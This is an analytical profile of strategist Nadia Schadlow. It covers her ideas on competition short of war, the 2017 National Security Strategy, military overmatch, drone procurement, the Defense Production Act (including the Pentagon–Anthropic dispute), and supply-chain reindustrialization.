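# Nadia Schadlow on AI, Technology and US–China Competition

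## Schadlow's career, the 2017 strategy and competition short of war

Nadia Schadlow is an American strategist who led the drafting of the 2017 National Security Strategy as a White House official in the first Trump administration. The strategy named China and Russia as powers competing against the United States. She is now a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Her subjects include supply chains, munitions, batteries and, less often, artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this work draws on an argument about how states behave when they are not at war, which she had outlined by 2012.

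### Career and advisory roles

Schadlow studied government and Soviet studies at Cornell University, then earned a master's degree and a doctorate at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). She worked in the Defense Department and served from 2006 to 2009 on the Defense Policy Board, which gives the Pentagon outside advice. At the Smith Richardson Foundation, a funder of policy research, she managed grants on postwar reconstruction, foreign aid and cybersecurity. Under Trump she served on the National Security Council as deputy national security advisor for strategy. The Hudson Institute's page *Nadia Schadlow* also lists her as co-chair of the Hamilton Commission on Securing America's National Security Innovation Base.

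Several of Schadlow's advisory roles are relevant to her views on technology. *Who We Are*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), lists her on the board of advisors of SCSP, a policy group many of whose senior staff came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. DroneXL (2024) reported in June 2024 that she had joined the National Security Advisory Board of Skydio, an American drone maker. Skydio sells to the US military, so it has a commercial stake in the defense purchasing she writes about. *Nadia Schadlow*, a biography from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), mentions "several private sector advisory boards" without naming them.

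### Competition short of war

The day before the 2012 presidential election, Schadlow published a short article, *Competitive Engagement* (2012), in Small Wars Journal. She complained that neither Barack Obama nor Mitt Romney had explained how the United States would exert influence by anything other than force. Shrinking budgets were part of the problem, but she thought the larger part was that civilian agencies had no idea how to use aid against opposition. One of her examples is a girls' school in Afghanistan. Building it gives one group power over another, so somebody will resist, and an agency that has not worked out who stands to lose has no plan for the resistance. Soldiers and intelligence officers routinely ask who their opponents will be before they arrive, but in her account aid officials mostly do not.

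She wanted the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) to think competitively, and noted that the word "compete" did not appear in their latest major planning documents. She wanted them to map the local leaders, outside backers and interests in a place before running programs there, and to give officials in the field authority to change course as events unfolded, as in "mission command," the military practice of pushing decisions down to the lowest possible level. *Competitive Engagement* (2013), the version she wrote for the journal *Orbis*, argues that without this approach, Washington's nonmilitary instruments are weak and it relies on the armed forces for political and ideological results that force cannot produce.

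In *Peace and War*, Schadlow (2014) argued that Obama's foreign policy made using the military "almost unavoidable," even though he had promised to rely on it less. She reasoned that the space between peace and war is full of political, economic and security contests, and that rivals who cannot match American firepower prefer to compete there. A government that neglects those contests, she argued, gradually loses its influence over them, and by the time a crisis comes, only military options are left.

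Her cases vary in strength. Libya supports her fairly directly, since a US-led coalition helped overthrow the dictator with no serious plan for the political order afterward, and Obama later expressed regret about that. In Iraq, she argues, Washington mistook the departure of its troops for the end of the war, though the struggle among Iraq's communities went on; she calls it narcissism to define a conflict by whether Americans are fighting in it. The Syrian case is more speculative. Samantha Ravich, a former adviser to Vice President Cheney, recalls that Saudi Arabia was looking for American help against the Assad government as early as 2006. Schadlow infers from this that early support for the opposition would have given Washington more ways to influence events when civil war broke out in 2011. That may be right, but early support could also have brought on the war sooner or tied the United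 States to one side of it, and she does not weigh those risks.

Her book *War and the Art of Governance: Consolidating Combat Success into Political Victory* (2017) addresses the same problem at the point where fighting stops. It covers the political and economic reconstruction that the United States has faced during its wars, and its thesis is that winning battles does not determine who governs.

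### Political warfare and the gray zone

Her idea overlaps with two common terms, political warfare and the gray zone. Political warfare is the use of propaganda, economic pressure, covert action and other means short of war to weaken a rival. The gray zone is hostile action between states that stays below the level of open war. The two often coincide, but political warfare is defined by a state's methods and purpose rather than the level of hostility. A navy that crowds a neighbor's fishing boats off a disputed reef is acting in the gray zone without much propaganda or subversion, and a government can continue political warfare after open war begins.

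Russian influence campaigns online are both political warfare and gray-zone activity. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017) lists their parts as covert intelligence operations, false online personas, state-funded media, third-party intermediaries and paid "trolls." In such a campaign, intelligence officers might steal a political party's emails. An invented persona, posing as a local activist, would then publish the most damaging ones. State broadcasters would report the leak as news, and paid commenters would push it toward users whose interests and opinions suggest that they will believe it. This is political warfare because it aims to turn citizens against their own institutions. It stays in the gray zone because nobody has fired a shot and Moscow can deny everything, and the victim has no obvious military reply. Technology makes the theft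 possible from a distance, hides who is behind the campaign, and lets a small staff reach millions of people selectively, though none of these steps strictly needs AI.

*Welcome to the Competition* (Schadlow, 2017), published six days after Trump's first inauguration, opened with Russia's cyberattacks. It cited a Latvian defense official's view that an enemy can win without a battle by breaking a society's will to protect its values. Schadlow was impatient with policy experts for debating the terms "hybrid warfare," "political warfare" and "gray zone" while "our adversaries refine their methods." Whatever the label, she argued, the practical problem was how to compete and gain influence, or achieve what she called "political overmatch," adapting a military term for lopsided advantage. Her complaint about the debate over names is fair, but the distinctions between these terms are still useful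 because a government choosing its response needs to know both what was done to it and how close to war it came.

### The 2017 National Security Strategy

US law requires the president to send Congress a national security strategy. Trump's first, dated December 2017, is organized around four vital interests:

- protecting the American people, the homeland and the American way of life;
- promoting American prosperity;
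- preserving peace through strength;
- advancing American influence.

The White House wrote that China and Russia "challenge American power, influence, and interests," and called both "revisionist powers," meaning states that want to change the existing order. It said China seeks to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific and spread its state-driven economic model, while Russia seeks to restore its standing as a great power and establish spheres of influence near its borders. For two decades, American policy had assumed that trade and membership in international institutions would turn rivals into trustworthy partners. The White House judged this mostly false, but added that the intentions of both countries were "not necessarily fixed" and that the United States was ready to cooperate where interests aligned.

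Schadlow's old theme appears in the 2017 strategy's pages on military power. The White House wrote that Americans tend to see states as either "at peace" or "at war," when the world is "an arena of continuous competition." It said that adversaries work patiently below the threshold of open conflict and that their small gains add up to a new status quo.

The strategy's main idea about technology is the National Security Innovation Base. The White House defined it as "the American network of knowledge, capabilities, and people" that turns ideas into innovations and discoveries into successful products and companies, and that protects and enhances the American way of life. The network includes universities, the National Laboratories and private companies, with the defense industry as only one part. Many of the technologies in modern weapons begin in universities and ordinary businesses, so a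 government that protects only its arms makers leaves much important technology unprotected.

The White House estimated that competitors such as China steal intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars each year. It also warned that rivals use "largely legitimate, legal transfers and relationships" to reach American experts and fill gaps in their own capabilities. Its remedies included more counterintelligence, better data protection, possible visa restrictions on science and engineering students from some countries, and a stronger Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks.

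The last of these shows why the concept is difficult to apply. Foreign students can take knowledge out of the country, but they are also a large part of how the base renews itself. The White House acknowledged this in the same sentence, noting the need to recruit "the most advanced technical workforce," but gave no rule for choosing between protecting knowledge and recruiting talent. Because the definition covers nearly all of American research, it does not help officials decide what to protect first.

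### AI in the strategy

The strategy has 55 numbered pages, and AI comes up by name in four sentences.

| Page | Content of the sentence | Use or threat |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | AI is the last of eight emerging technologies that the government will prioritize, after data science, encryption, gene editing and others | Economic growth and security in general |
| 20 | The field of AI is progressing rapidly | Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons |
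| 34 | Competitors will combine personal and commercial data with intelligence collection and with analysis based on AI and machine learning | Growing risks to US national security, in a passage on propaganda |
| 35 | China uses data and AI to rate its citizens' loyalty to the state | Ratings that determine jobs "and more" |

Energy, by comparison, has a section of nearly two pages. A few other passages touch on AI without naming it, including a remark that advances in computing and autonomy are already changing how the United States fights, and a pledge to deploy secure 5G networks. The two threats that the White House spelled out are both about information: rivals learning enough about Americans to manipulate them, and the Chinese state watching its own people. It gave no source for the claim about loyalty ratings. Autonomous weapons appear only as an example of how broad the field is.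 None of the four sentences on AI deals with systems that fail or escape control, or with a race to build them. Presenting the document as an early AI strategy therefore reads later concerns back into it. Its contribution to later technology policy was the innovation base, which gave a reason to treat commercial laboratories as a security matter whatever they were making.

### Drafter and administration

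MITRE, a nonprofit research organization where Schadlow was a visiting fellow, calls her the 2017 strategy's "chief architect" on its page *Nadia Schadlow, Ph.D.*, and NACD credits her with advancing the concept of the innovation base. Both descriptions come from biographies by organizations she has worked with, though nothing suggests that they exaggerate. Her superior, the national security advisor H.R. McMaster, supervised the writing, according to RealClearWire's *Trump National Security Strategy Mirrors Trump World* (2025). The policy was the president's, and in the letter that sent the document to Congress, Trump (2017) called it "my guidance and direction."

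Schadlow's earlier publications suggest roughly which parts of the 2017 strategy match her own views. The passages on continuous competition, and the instruction that diplomats "embrace a competitive mindset," repeat what she had been writing since 2012. Two references to consolidating military gains, the subject of her book, probably do too. The border wall, tax reform and "energy dominance" have no precedent in those essays and look like the administration's program. The four sentences on AI could have come from anyone in the process, so it would be a mistake to quote them as her opinion. Even a close match shows only that she agreed with the text, since McMaster and others may have held the same views.

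### What changed in 2025

Trump's second administration published a new strategy in December 2025, and Schadlow had no part in the internal work on it. Asked in The Wire China's interview *Trump 2.0's National Security Strategy* how the approach to China had changed, she said she saw no significant differences. She said both administrations regarded China as an unfair economic competitor, a power trying to dominate the Indo-Pacific, and a technological challenge because it controls critical inputs to American supply chains. She rejected the suggestion of a dovish turn and attributed the milder wording to a wish to keep room for negotiation and perhaps a summit. She did point to the greater prominence of the Western Hemisphere as a change, which she attributed to concern over illegal migration and welcomed as a way of keeping Chinese influence out of the region.

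Most other specialists read the document differently. Acton, Brechenmacher and colleagues (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called it a "stunning departure" from earlier strategies, including the 2017 one. Trachtenberg (2026), in *Parsing the New National Security Strategy*, found that it "virtually ignores" the first Trump administration's warnings about China and Russia. Even Schadlow's Hudson colleague Rebeccah Heinrichs thought it unusual because, unlike the 2017 and 2022 strategies, it did not explain the risks that adversaries pose.

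Schadlow and her critics disagree partly because they judge the document by different things. Schadlow looks at its objectives, which include keeping the dollar as the world's reserve currency, staying ahead in technology, having the strongest military and deterring a war over Taiwan. She reasons that because China stands in the way of most of these, pursuing them "will require a more hawkish approach." Her critics look at whether the document describes the rival at all. She observes that it mentions China 21 times, but that count doesn't show how it portrays China. The critics have the better case about what the text says. Schadlow is forecasting where the objectives will lead, and her forecast depends on officials drawing a conclusion that the document leaves out. Her argument is also a little odd coming from her, because the 2017 strategy stood out for naming the great-power rivals and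 their aims, and she had spent years arguing that Washington loses contests it does not recognize.

### Is competition a goal?

One objection to the whole approach is that competition is a condition states find themselves in, and calling for more of it does not tell a government what to achieve. The Carnegie Council (2019), presenting a talk with the analyst Ali Wyne, asked what the United States is competing for and what "victory" would look like. In a later Carnegie Council discussion, Wyne argued that a framework of great-power competition could leave the country defensive and reactive, and get in the way of its own renewal. If the aim is simply to compete, China sets the agenda, because whatever it does next becomes something to counter. Shortly after the strategy came out, Mazarr and Kofman (2018) made the related argument that Washington's insistence on military and geopolitical predominance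 could make the new era far more confrontational and zero-sum than it needs to be.

A reply has to be pieced together from Schadlow's earlier work. She never proposed competing for its own sake. In 2012 she wanted agencies to define their political objectives before looking for obstacles and opportunities, and in 2014 she accused Obama of putting military means ahead of political ends. She called American policy "reactive" before Wyne applied the word to hers. In 2017 she asked for specialists who would look for openings as systematically as analysts look for threats, which is at least an attempt to keep the initiative. She would probably deny that the competition can end in victory. In 2014 she wrote that peace "must be actively and consistently maintained." The 2017 strategy is compatible with that view. Its aims include keeping any single power from dominating key regions, and it states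 that competition "does not always mean hostility."

This is a better answer to the charge of aimlessness than to Mazarr and Kofman. A government can tell roughly whether it is preventing one power from dominating a region. The strategy also calls for preserving a lead in research and technology, which is harder to set limits on because a rival can always try to catch up. Neither the strategy nor her essays from those years specify how large a lead would be enough.

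## AI, commercial technology and military advantage

In October 2024, a month before the presidential election, Schadlow proposed that a second Trump administration go beyond competing and adopt "a strategy of overmatch." With this proposal, made in the Foreign Affairs article *How America Can Regain Its Edge in Great Power Competition*, she came closer to saying how large a lead she had in mind.

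### Overmatch

Military planners use "overmatch" to mean combining capabilities on a scale that ensures "lopsided victories" in combat. Forces that have it can seize the initiative and move freely, while the enemy can only react. Schadlow applies the term to whole countries. She wants the United States to hold "sizable advantages" over its adversaries in military power, political influence and economic strength, but she does not specify how large those advantages should be.

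Schadlow begins with the success of the 2017 strategy. She argues that by 2024 much of the American foreign policy community had accepted that the great powers were competing, but the risks had grown faster than the response to them. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were cooperating more closely, Russia and Iran were engaged in regional wars, and she thought these conflicts could lead to a wider one.

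She puts military power first because it secures the country's other advantages. She says American defense planning essentially assumes a single major conflict, and she wants forces that can sustain campaigns in multiple regions, probably because America's rivals are cooperating. If the United States could fight only one large war, a war in Europe would leave it little to deter China from attacking Taiwan. She accepts that the forces she wants would require a buildup similar in scale to Ronald Reagan's in the 1980s.

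Schadlow prefers asymmetric weapons, which exploit an opponent's weak points, to matching each rival "platform by platform" (a platform is a ship, aircraft or vehicle that carries weapons). Ukraine, for example, has used drones to disable Russian tanks and warships. In a war over Taiwan, China would fight close to home and with more weapons. Long-range antiship missiles would reduce both advantages, because American forces could fire them from far away and a single hit could disable a ship that took years to build.

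At the end of the essay, Schadlow denies that the goal is primacy. "That era has passed," she writes, because other countries have grown stronger. She also concedes that the United States will struggle to build overwhelming strength in every theater. Her denial is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, because a country that can win lopsided victories in several regions and leads its rivals economically and politically has most of what people usually mean by primacy. Perhaps she thinks of primacy as a rank held everywhere at once and of overmatch as a margin to seek in the contests that matter most, but she does not say which contests those are.

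The essay never mentions AI. Schadlow bases her argument on drones, missiles and "superior technology." That phrase could certainly include AI, but anyone who quotes the essay as a case for winning an AI race is adding their own inference.

### Schadlow on AI

Schadlow has said much less about AI itself. In May 2026 she gave an interview at the AI+ Expo, SCSP's *America's AI Blind Spots*, which the Hudson Institute announced as a conversation about "America's technology adoption, infrastructure, and cognitive warfare." An earlier interview, SCSP's *Pillars of American National Security Strategy*, covered outmatching competitors and regulatory reform as a way to preserve national power. These descriptions give her topics but not her positions, and SCSP's own publications cannot supply them. *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, 2025), SCSP's report on the changing character of war, lists her as an adviser,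 not an author.

Adoption means getting a technology out of the laboratory and into daily use. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that adoption matters militarily because armed forces take years to absorb AI, so a slight lead over China in model quality means little on the battlefield. Schadlow's writing on drones and munitions similarly emphasizes how quickly the Pentagon can buy and field what industry already makes.

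Cognitive warfare is the attempt to weaken an opponent by influencing how its people take in information, reason and make decisions. Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads* (2026) describes a dispute among specialists over whether it is a new, separate domain of combat or psychological operations with better tools. Giordano and Schmidle's *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace* (2026) treats it as a separate domain and covers neuroscience as well as AI. On either view, it is narrower than political warfare, which also includes economic pressure, and it can target soldiers in an open war as well as voters in peacetime.

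AI matters here mainly because it makes influence campaigns cheaper and faster. In the Russian campaigns that the 2017 strategy described, people had to write the posts and run the false personas. According to The Cipher Brief's *The U.S. Is in the Midst of a Perfect Cognitive Warfare Storm*, software can now do much of this. It can clone voices, produce material in several languages and adjust it subtly for selected audiences, often well before the facts are known. For instance, it could present a false rumor about conscription to parents as a threat to their children and to veterans as an insult to the army. Schadlow was already interested in the underlying problem in January 2017, when she cited the Latvian official's warning about breaking a society's will.

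### Who should build the drones?

Schadlow's most detailed argument about a technology close to AI concerns drones. She calls them "unmanned autonomous systems" but does not discuss the software that makes them autonomous. In *Commercial innovation, not government production, will win the drone war* (November 2025), she opposed SkyFoundry, a proposal then before Congress as part of the annual defense bill. It would have set up a government-owned plant under the Army Materiel Command to make up to one million small drones.

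Schadlow thought the plant contradicted the administration's own policy of rebuilding manufacturing through private business. She also expected it to cut soldiers off from the innovations of dozens of American drone companies, and to take scarce magnets, motors and electronics away from those companies. Many of these parts come from China, which has already restricted some exports. Her last reason was the condition of the government's existing plants and depots, which by some estimates need about $3 billion of overdue maintenance and modernization.

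The evidence best supports her point about innovation. CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a think-tank report based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainians, describes how Ukraine created a "commercial-first" market for drones with a separate budget. It recommends decentralization and competition to the United States, though it calls the Ukrainian case "not conclusive." Her point about parts is weaker, because a million drones need the same number of motors whoever assembles them. The shortage would therefore limit private firms too, and a state plant would mostly change who gets the motors.

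Capacity is a harder problem for Schadlow. According to the Hoover Institution, existing American and European producers cannot make high-capability drones even in the thousands that sustained, intense combat would require. China's state-backed DJI has 76 percent of the global commercial market for small drones. Schadlow proposes purchase commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product that a firm has yet to make in quantity. For example, a company with a good prototype might need $50 million for a factory, but banks may not lend on the hope of an Army order. With a signed commitment for 100,000 drones, the company could borrow against the expected revenue. The government would take on a real risk that it will no longer want that model when the drones arrive, because the technology changes so fast.

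Schadlow would keep some parts of SkyFoundry, including a working group with industry and a hub for lessons from recent wars. She would also let companies use government sites to test and develop prototypes. In another op-ed, she welcomed Pentagon plans for a "munitions campus," so she does not object to every public facility. The drone article discloses that she advises a US drone company, which gives her a stake in the question because a government plant could take orders away from such firms.

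### The Defense Production Act

The law already allows purchase commitments. Two months before the drone article, Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* examined how Washington uses the 1950 act, which Congress passed to supply American forces in the Korean War. Three of the act's seven parts remain in effect.

| Part | What it allows | Use from 2018 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | The president can make firms accept defense contracts and fill them before other orders | More than two million priority contracts by the Defense Department |
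| Title III | Agencies can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments to expand production | 222 investments worth about $3.2 billion, but only one direct loan and no loan guarantees |
| Title VII | Agencies can survey industry and form "voluntary agreements" that give cooperating firms antitrust protection | Three voluntary agreements |

Schadlow judges the record mixed. In 2007 the Pentagon used Title I to give mine-resistant vehicles priority for steel while roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq. During the pandemic, purchase commitments led firms to build vaccine capacity before regulators had approved the vaccines. Outside such emergencies, she found few lasting gains for whole industries and no comprehensive study of what the money had achieved. She partly blames the reliance on grants. A snapshot of fiscal year 2025 showed 28 grants and no use of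 the other financial tools. She argues that a grant can fill a gap at one company, but guarantees and commitments draw in private capital.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) once defined national defense as mainly military and atomic programs, but the definition now extends to energy, homeland security and emergency preparedness. Presidents have used the act for baby formula and solar panels. Schadlow wants Congress to tighten the definition and require every project either to expand domestic capacity that the armed forces need or to protect a critical point in the system whose loss would impair fighting or deterrence. She calls the DPA "the wrong vehicle" for projects that do neither.

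Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, shares Schadlow's complaint about drift but objects more broadly to presidents of both parties subsidizing favored industries. Schadlow's reform would let presidents continue to do so in a narrower range of industries. How much narrower is uncertain, since almost any chip, battery or mineral has some military use. Schadlow tries to limit the range by requiring each decision to match a published plan for the sector or a validated requirement.

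The Pentagon has since taken up voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, a tool Schadlow recommended. Roque (2026), in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, quotes Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary for industrial base policy, on using these agreements to let companies work together on supply problems and "essentially collude." Schadlow had complained that the process must involve the attorney general, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and Congress before anyone can draft an agreement's details.

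### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use," as Lawfare reported. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth threatened on February 24 to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to tailor its model to military needs. He chose the supply-chain designation. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)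 reported.

The National Security Institute's *Dr. Nadia Schadlow in the News* lists Schadlow among those quoted in a February 28 article on the dispute, "Pentagon prepares unprecedented action in standoff with Anthropic." Her two 2025 publications predate the dispute, so they show only how her general principles would apply to it.

Those principles mostly count against using the act. The military already had Claude and had used it in the raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The dispute was over terms of use. Schadlow wants to judge the act by "wafers, motors, hulls, skilled workers, and cycle-time reductions," and lifting Anthropic's restrictions would have added no factories, chips or engineers. Her favorable example of Title I, the steel for armored vehicles, had suppliers deliver an existing product sooner, whereas Hegseth wanted a company to change its product. In the drone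 article, she wrote that the government's role is "to catalyze and incentivize."

A defender of Hegseth could reasonably answer that a supplier able to refuse lawful military work is the kind of weak point Schadlow wants to protect against. She asks for an industrial base that can "continuously update hardware and software," and a company that keeps updating its product keeps some control over it. Schadlow values commercial suppliers for their speed and inventiveness, but neither publication discusses a supplier that disagrees with the Pentagon about how to use its product. Lawfare argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI, which would at least fit her wish for Congress to define the act's purpose more tightly.

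Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory," according to Security Management's *Anthropic Refusal*, because one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential. Those descriptions can both be true, since an unreliable supplier is more dangerous when the customer cannot do without it. The two remedies still conflict, however, and the designation is also awkward for Schadlow's approach. Declining to buy from Anthropic would fit her belief in competition among suppliers, but blacklisting it could deter the new firms she wants the Pentagon to attract. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) warned that the standoff could undermine the Pentagon's efforts to adopt AI.

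### Costs and risks of overmatch

The 2026 war with Iran showed how far the United States is from being able to fight several long campaigns. *Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026) found that the war had severely depleted American stocks of interceptors and precision-guided munitions, which will take years to replace. It also concluded that the country lacks both the weapons and the industrial capacity to counter China's growing arsenal. The paper recommends "precise mass," meaning large numbers of cheap drones, sensors and related systems that commanders can accept losing. Its findings support Schadlow's warnings about industry, and its recommendation supports her preference for asymmetric weapons. However, its goal is more modest than overmatch, since it seeks enough weapons to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan or make it fail.

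Even in Schadlow's own examples, drones helped Ukraine resist a stronger army without giving it lopsided superiority, and an enemy can use them against American forces too. The defense analyst Paul Scharre (2026) argues that drones and AI are spreading so cheaply that the United States will not have the kind of lead it once had in stealth and precision-guided weapons. Adil Husain's *The Overmatch Trap* makes the harsher claim that a declining power that pursues overmatch pays more for each gain and gets less from it. Schadlow concedes that overwhelming strength in every theater is unlikely, so she could settle for blocking an attack wherever overmatch costs too much. That would be sensible, but it would make overmatch a goal in some theaters rather than the standard for planning the whole force.

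Pursuing overmatch could also provoke rivals to build more. Two countries cannot both have overmatch against each other, so if Chinese planners reason as Schadlow does, every American gain gives them cause to respond. She would point out that America's rivals already "are arming at a rapid pace." That is good evidence that American weakness does not stop a buildup, but it doesn't show whether a large American lead would speed one up. The risk depends partly on which weapons the United States chooses. Antiship missiles mainly threaten an invasion fleet, while the intermediate-range ballistic missiles she also recommends could strike the Chinese mainland.

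Adopting AI quickly also risks making armed forces dependent on systems before they know how often those systems fail. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran and used AI to synthesize intelligence, help prioritize targets and build strike packages. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, human reviewers would have had to catch about 130 misjudged targets. Amodei argued that fully autonomous weapons cannot yet exercise the judgment of trained troops and that the guardrails they need "don't exist today."

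Schadlow's formula for buying drones, "Compete for ideas, contract for speed, and buy at scale," has no separate step for proving that a system works. Her report on the Defense Production Act better addresses this gap. In it, she insists that spending money is not an outcome and wants agencies to publish what their projects have achieved. By that standard, the Pentagon would measure a targeting system's errors as well as how quickly it fielded the system. It could do that testing at the government sites she proposes opening to companies.

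## Supply chains, Huawei and controls on chips

Schadlow's plan for overmatch assumes that American industry can replace weapons as fast as a long war uses them up. In her 2024 Foreign Affairs essay, she doubts it can while China supplies so many of the parts. She proposes economic sovereignty, a country's ability to make or obtain essential goods without depending on unfriendly states.

### How dependence becomes leverage

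Her main example is magnets. China makes over 90 percent of the world's rare-earth permanent magnets, which are vital parts of many US military systems. By her figures, an Arleigh Burke–class destroyer takes nearly 5,200 pounds of rare-earth material, some of it in the magnets of its propulsion system, guidance systems and weapons. China could stop deliveries or threaten to. An American president would then have to plan for a war in which the factories making replacement weapons might run out of parts, and China could press its demands knowing this. Schadlow concludes that as long as Beijing controls these inputs, the United States "may not be able to outmatch China in a potential conflict," so production has to move to the United States or friendly countries.

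Events in 2025 supported the claim about leverage. During that year's trade war, China restricted exports of rare earths and magnets. On a panel with Schadlow at Hudson Institute's *Chokeholds and Choices* (2025), Gerard DiPippo of the RAND China Research Center said that China had arguably fought the United States to a draw with its own export controls for the first time. In the truce that followed, Washington lifted some controls on technology in return for China's agreement to resume magnet exports.

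That was a trade dispute, though, and there is less evidence that the same would hold in a war. Schadlow's destroyer figure shows that warships contain rare earths, but not how much of the material comes from China or how hard it would be to store. Even three destroyers a year would need less than eight tons, which the Pentagon could stockpile. Missiles and drones are a harder case because armed forces use them up by the thousand, but her essay gives no figures for them.

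At the 2025 panel, she focused more on why nothing had changed. She said government reports had identified the problem with critical minerals for nearly 30 years, and the problem with drug ingredients for at least ten. She divided the task into four parts, which she abbreviated as UVOM: understanding the problem, seeing into the supply chain, setting objectives and choosing the means. She thought the country had managed the first and was getting better at the second, partly because AI helps analysts trace the more than 200,000 companies that supply US defense products. She was much less satisfied with the objectives, and asked "How much is enough?" and when Americans would know that they had become less dependent.

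### Bringing production home

Schadlow calls the remedy reindustrialization, the rebuilding of domestic manufacturing for security as well as prosperity. Her Hudson report *Reindustrialization: A Strategy for American Sovereignty and Security* appeared in December 2024, and her Foreign Affairs essay two months earlier lists the main measures. She starts with tariffs in key sectors, such as advanced batteries. A Chinese battery maker with state subsidies can sell below an American rival's costs, and a tariff narrows the gap. But she says tariffs alone are not enough, because environmental and other reviews delay new factories by years. She would streamline those reviews and add tax incentives for exports. To get what the United States lacks, she favors bilateral deals with countries such as Australia, for minerals, and the Arab states, for investment.

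She had worked on the same problem as co-chair of the Hamilton Commission with the Hudson Institute historian Arthur Herman. The bipartisan commission included two members of Congress and a former head of Pentagon purchasing. It was named after Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary. The institute's *Hamilton Commission on Securing America’s National Security Innovation Base* quotes his aim of making the country "independent of foreign nations for military and other essential supplies." The commission's first three subjects were lithium-ion batteries, semiconductors and advanced composite materials. Its stated concern in semiconductors was America's dependence on foreign suppliers, a separate problem from China's access to American chips.

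Schadlow, Herman and Brayden Helwig applied this approach to batteries in a Hudson Institute report. According to its summary, they wanted public support at every stage from mining to recycling, because China dominates them all. They also wanted research into substitutes for scarce minerals, so that American firms could overtake Chinese ones instead of copying them. The other two parts of their strategy were Pentagon support for military batteries, which have to meet more extreme specifications than commercial ones, and training for workers, with foreign experts where necessary.

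The battery strategy fits awkwardly with the energy policy in her 2024 essay. She argues there that when Americans and Europeans buy Chinese solar panels and batteries, they pay for the growth that entrenches China's control of those industries. She would rely mainly on oil and gas while Western renewable industries build up. That would reduce dependence on China in the short run but also shrink the home market for the batteries she wants American factories to make. Tariffs could reserve more of that smaller market for American firms, but she does not address whether it would be large enough to bring their costs down.

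Cost is the most obvious difficulty. Cameron Johnson, a supply-chain consultant who works in China, brought an American-made N95 mask to the 2025 panel. He said that during the pandemic, American organizations would not pay a penny more for a mask made in the US. Of the hundred or so US factories that had opened to make protective equipment, four were left. An investor who remembers that has little reason to pay for a magnet plant. Schadlow answered that the trouble was "not completely cost" and that people also disagreed about methods. She stressed purchase commitments, which she had recommended in her work on the Defense Production Act. These would give investors a guaranteed buyer in the government, but taxpayers would pay the higher price.

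After the 2024 election, she had sounded more hopeful about the cost. At Hudson Institute's *Big Ideas for America’s New National Security Team* (2024), she said that deregulation, supportive trade policy and plentiful energy would create the right conditions for manufacturing, and that this "doesn't necessarily cost money by the government." She also warned that cutting bureaucracy is different from shaping an outcome. One of her examples was energetics, the materials that make munitions explode or fly. She suggested that AI could help chemists find new compounds, but that the hard part was getting them from the laboratory into production, which requires permission to build a factory.

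According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the Trump administration's tariffs have made it more expensive to manufacture in America, the opposite of what they were meant to do. Tariffs raise manufacturing costs when they fall on the steel, parts and machines that factories buy. Schadlow asked for tariffs in key sectors, so the criticism applies to her only where a protected good is also an input for another industry, as batteries are for carmakers. According to a Hoover Institution summary, the economist Steve Davis argues more broadly that import tariffs are poorly suited to most national security objectives.

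Rush Doshi, a China specialist who served on Joe Biden's National Security Council, thinks the United States cannot solve the problem alone. He told the panel that China has twice America's manufacturing output, but that the United States and its allies together would have about 50 percent more than China. Schadlow accepted that scale requires allies, but worried that including them would complicate an effort Washington was already struggling to organize. They disagreed more plainly about Chinese investment. Doshi would admit Chinese manufacturers in some sectors under strict rules, so that Americans could learn from them as China once learned from foreigners. Schadlow said she would probably not admit them. In her view, the United States already has the inventions but lacks adoption and scale, and she doubted that China would help with either.

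### 5G and Huawei

Telecommunications was an early test of this way of thinking in Washington. Huawei, a Chinese company, became the largest maker of equipment for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. A phone company that buys Huawei's base stations because they are cheap then needs Huawei's spare parts and software updates for years. If Beijing ordered Huawei to help, the company might be able to spy on traffic or withhold repairs during a crisis. This dependence is harder to end than dependence on magnets because the operator has to replace equipment it has already installed.

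The 2017 National Security Strategy promised a secure 5G network across the country. In January 2018, Axios published a leaked National Security Council memo that proposed a single nationwide network within three years. The memo presented two main options: the government could pay for and build the network, or wireless companies could build competing networks. Ajit Pai, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, publicly opposed a government network, and the administration did not build one.

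Press reports identified the memo's author as Robert Spalding, an Air Force general who worked on strategic planning at the council. Schadlow also worked on strategy there, but that is not evidence that she wrote the memo or approved of it. If anything, her later work suggests she would disagree with it. In 2025 she opposed a government-owned drone factory because she thought private companies would innovate faster, and the same objection could be made to a government-owned phone network.

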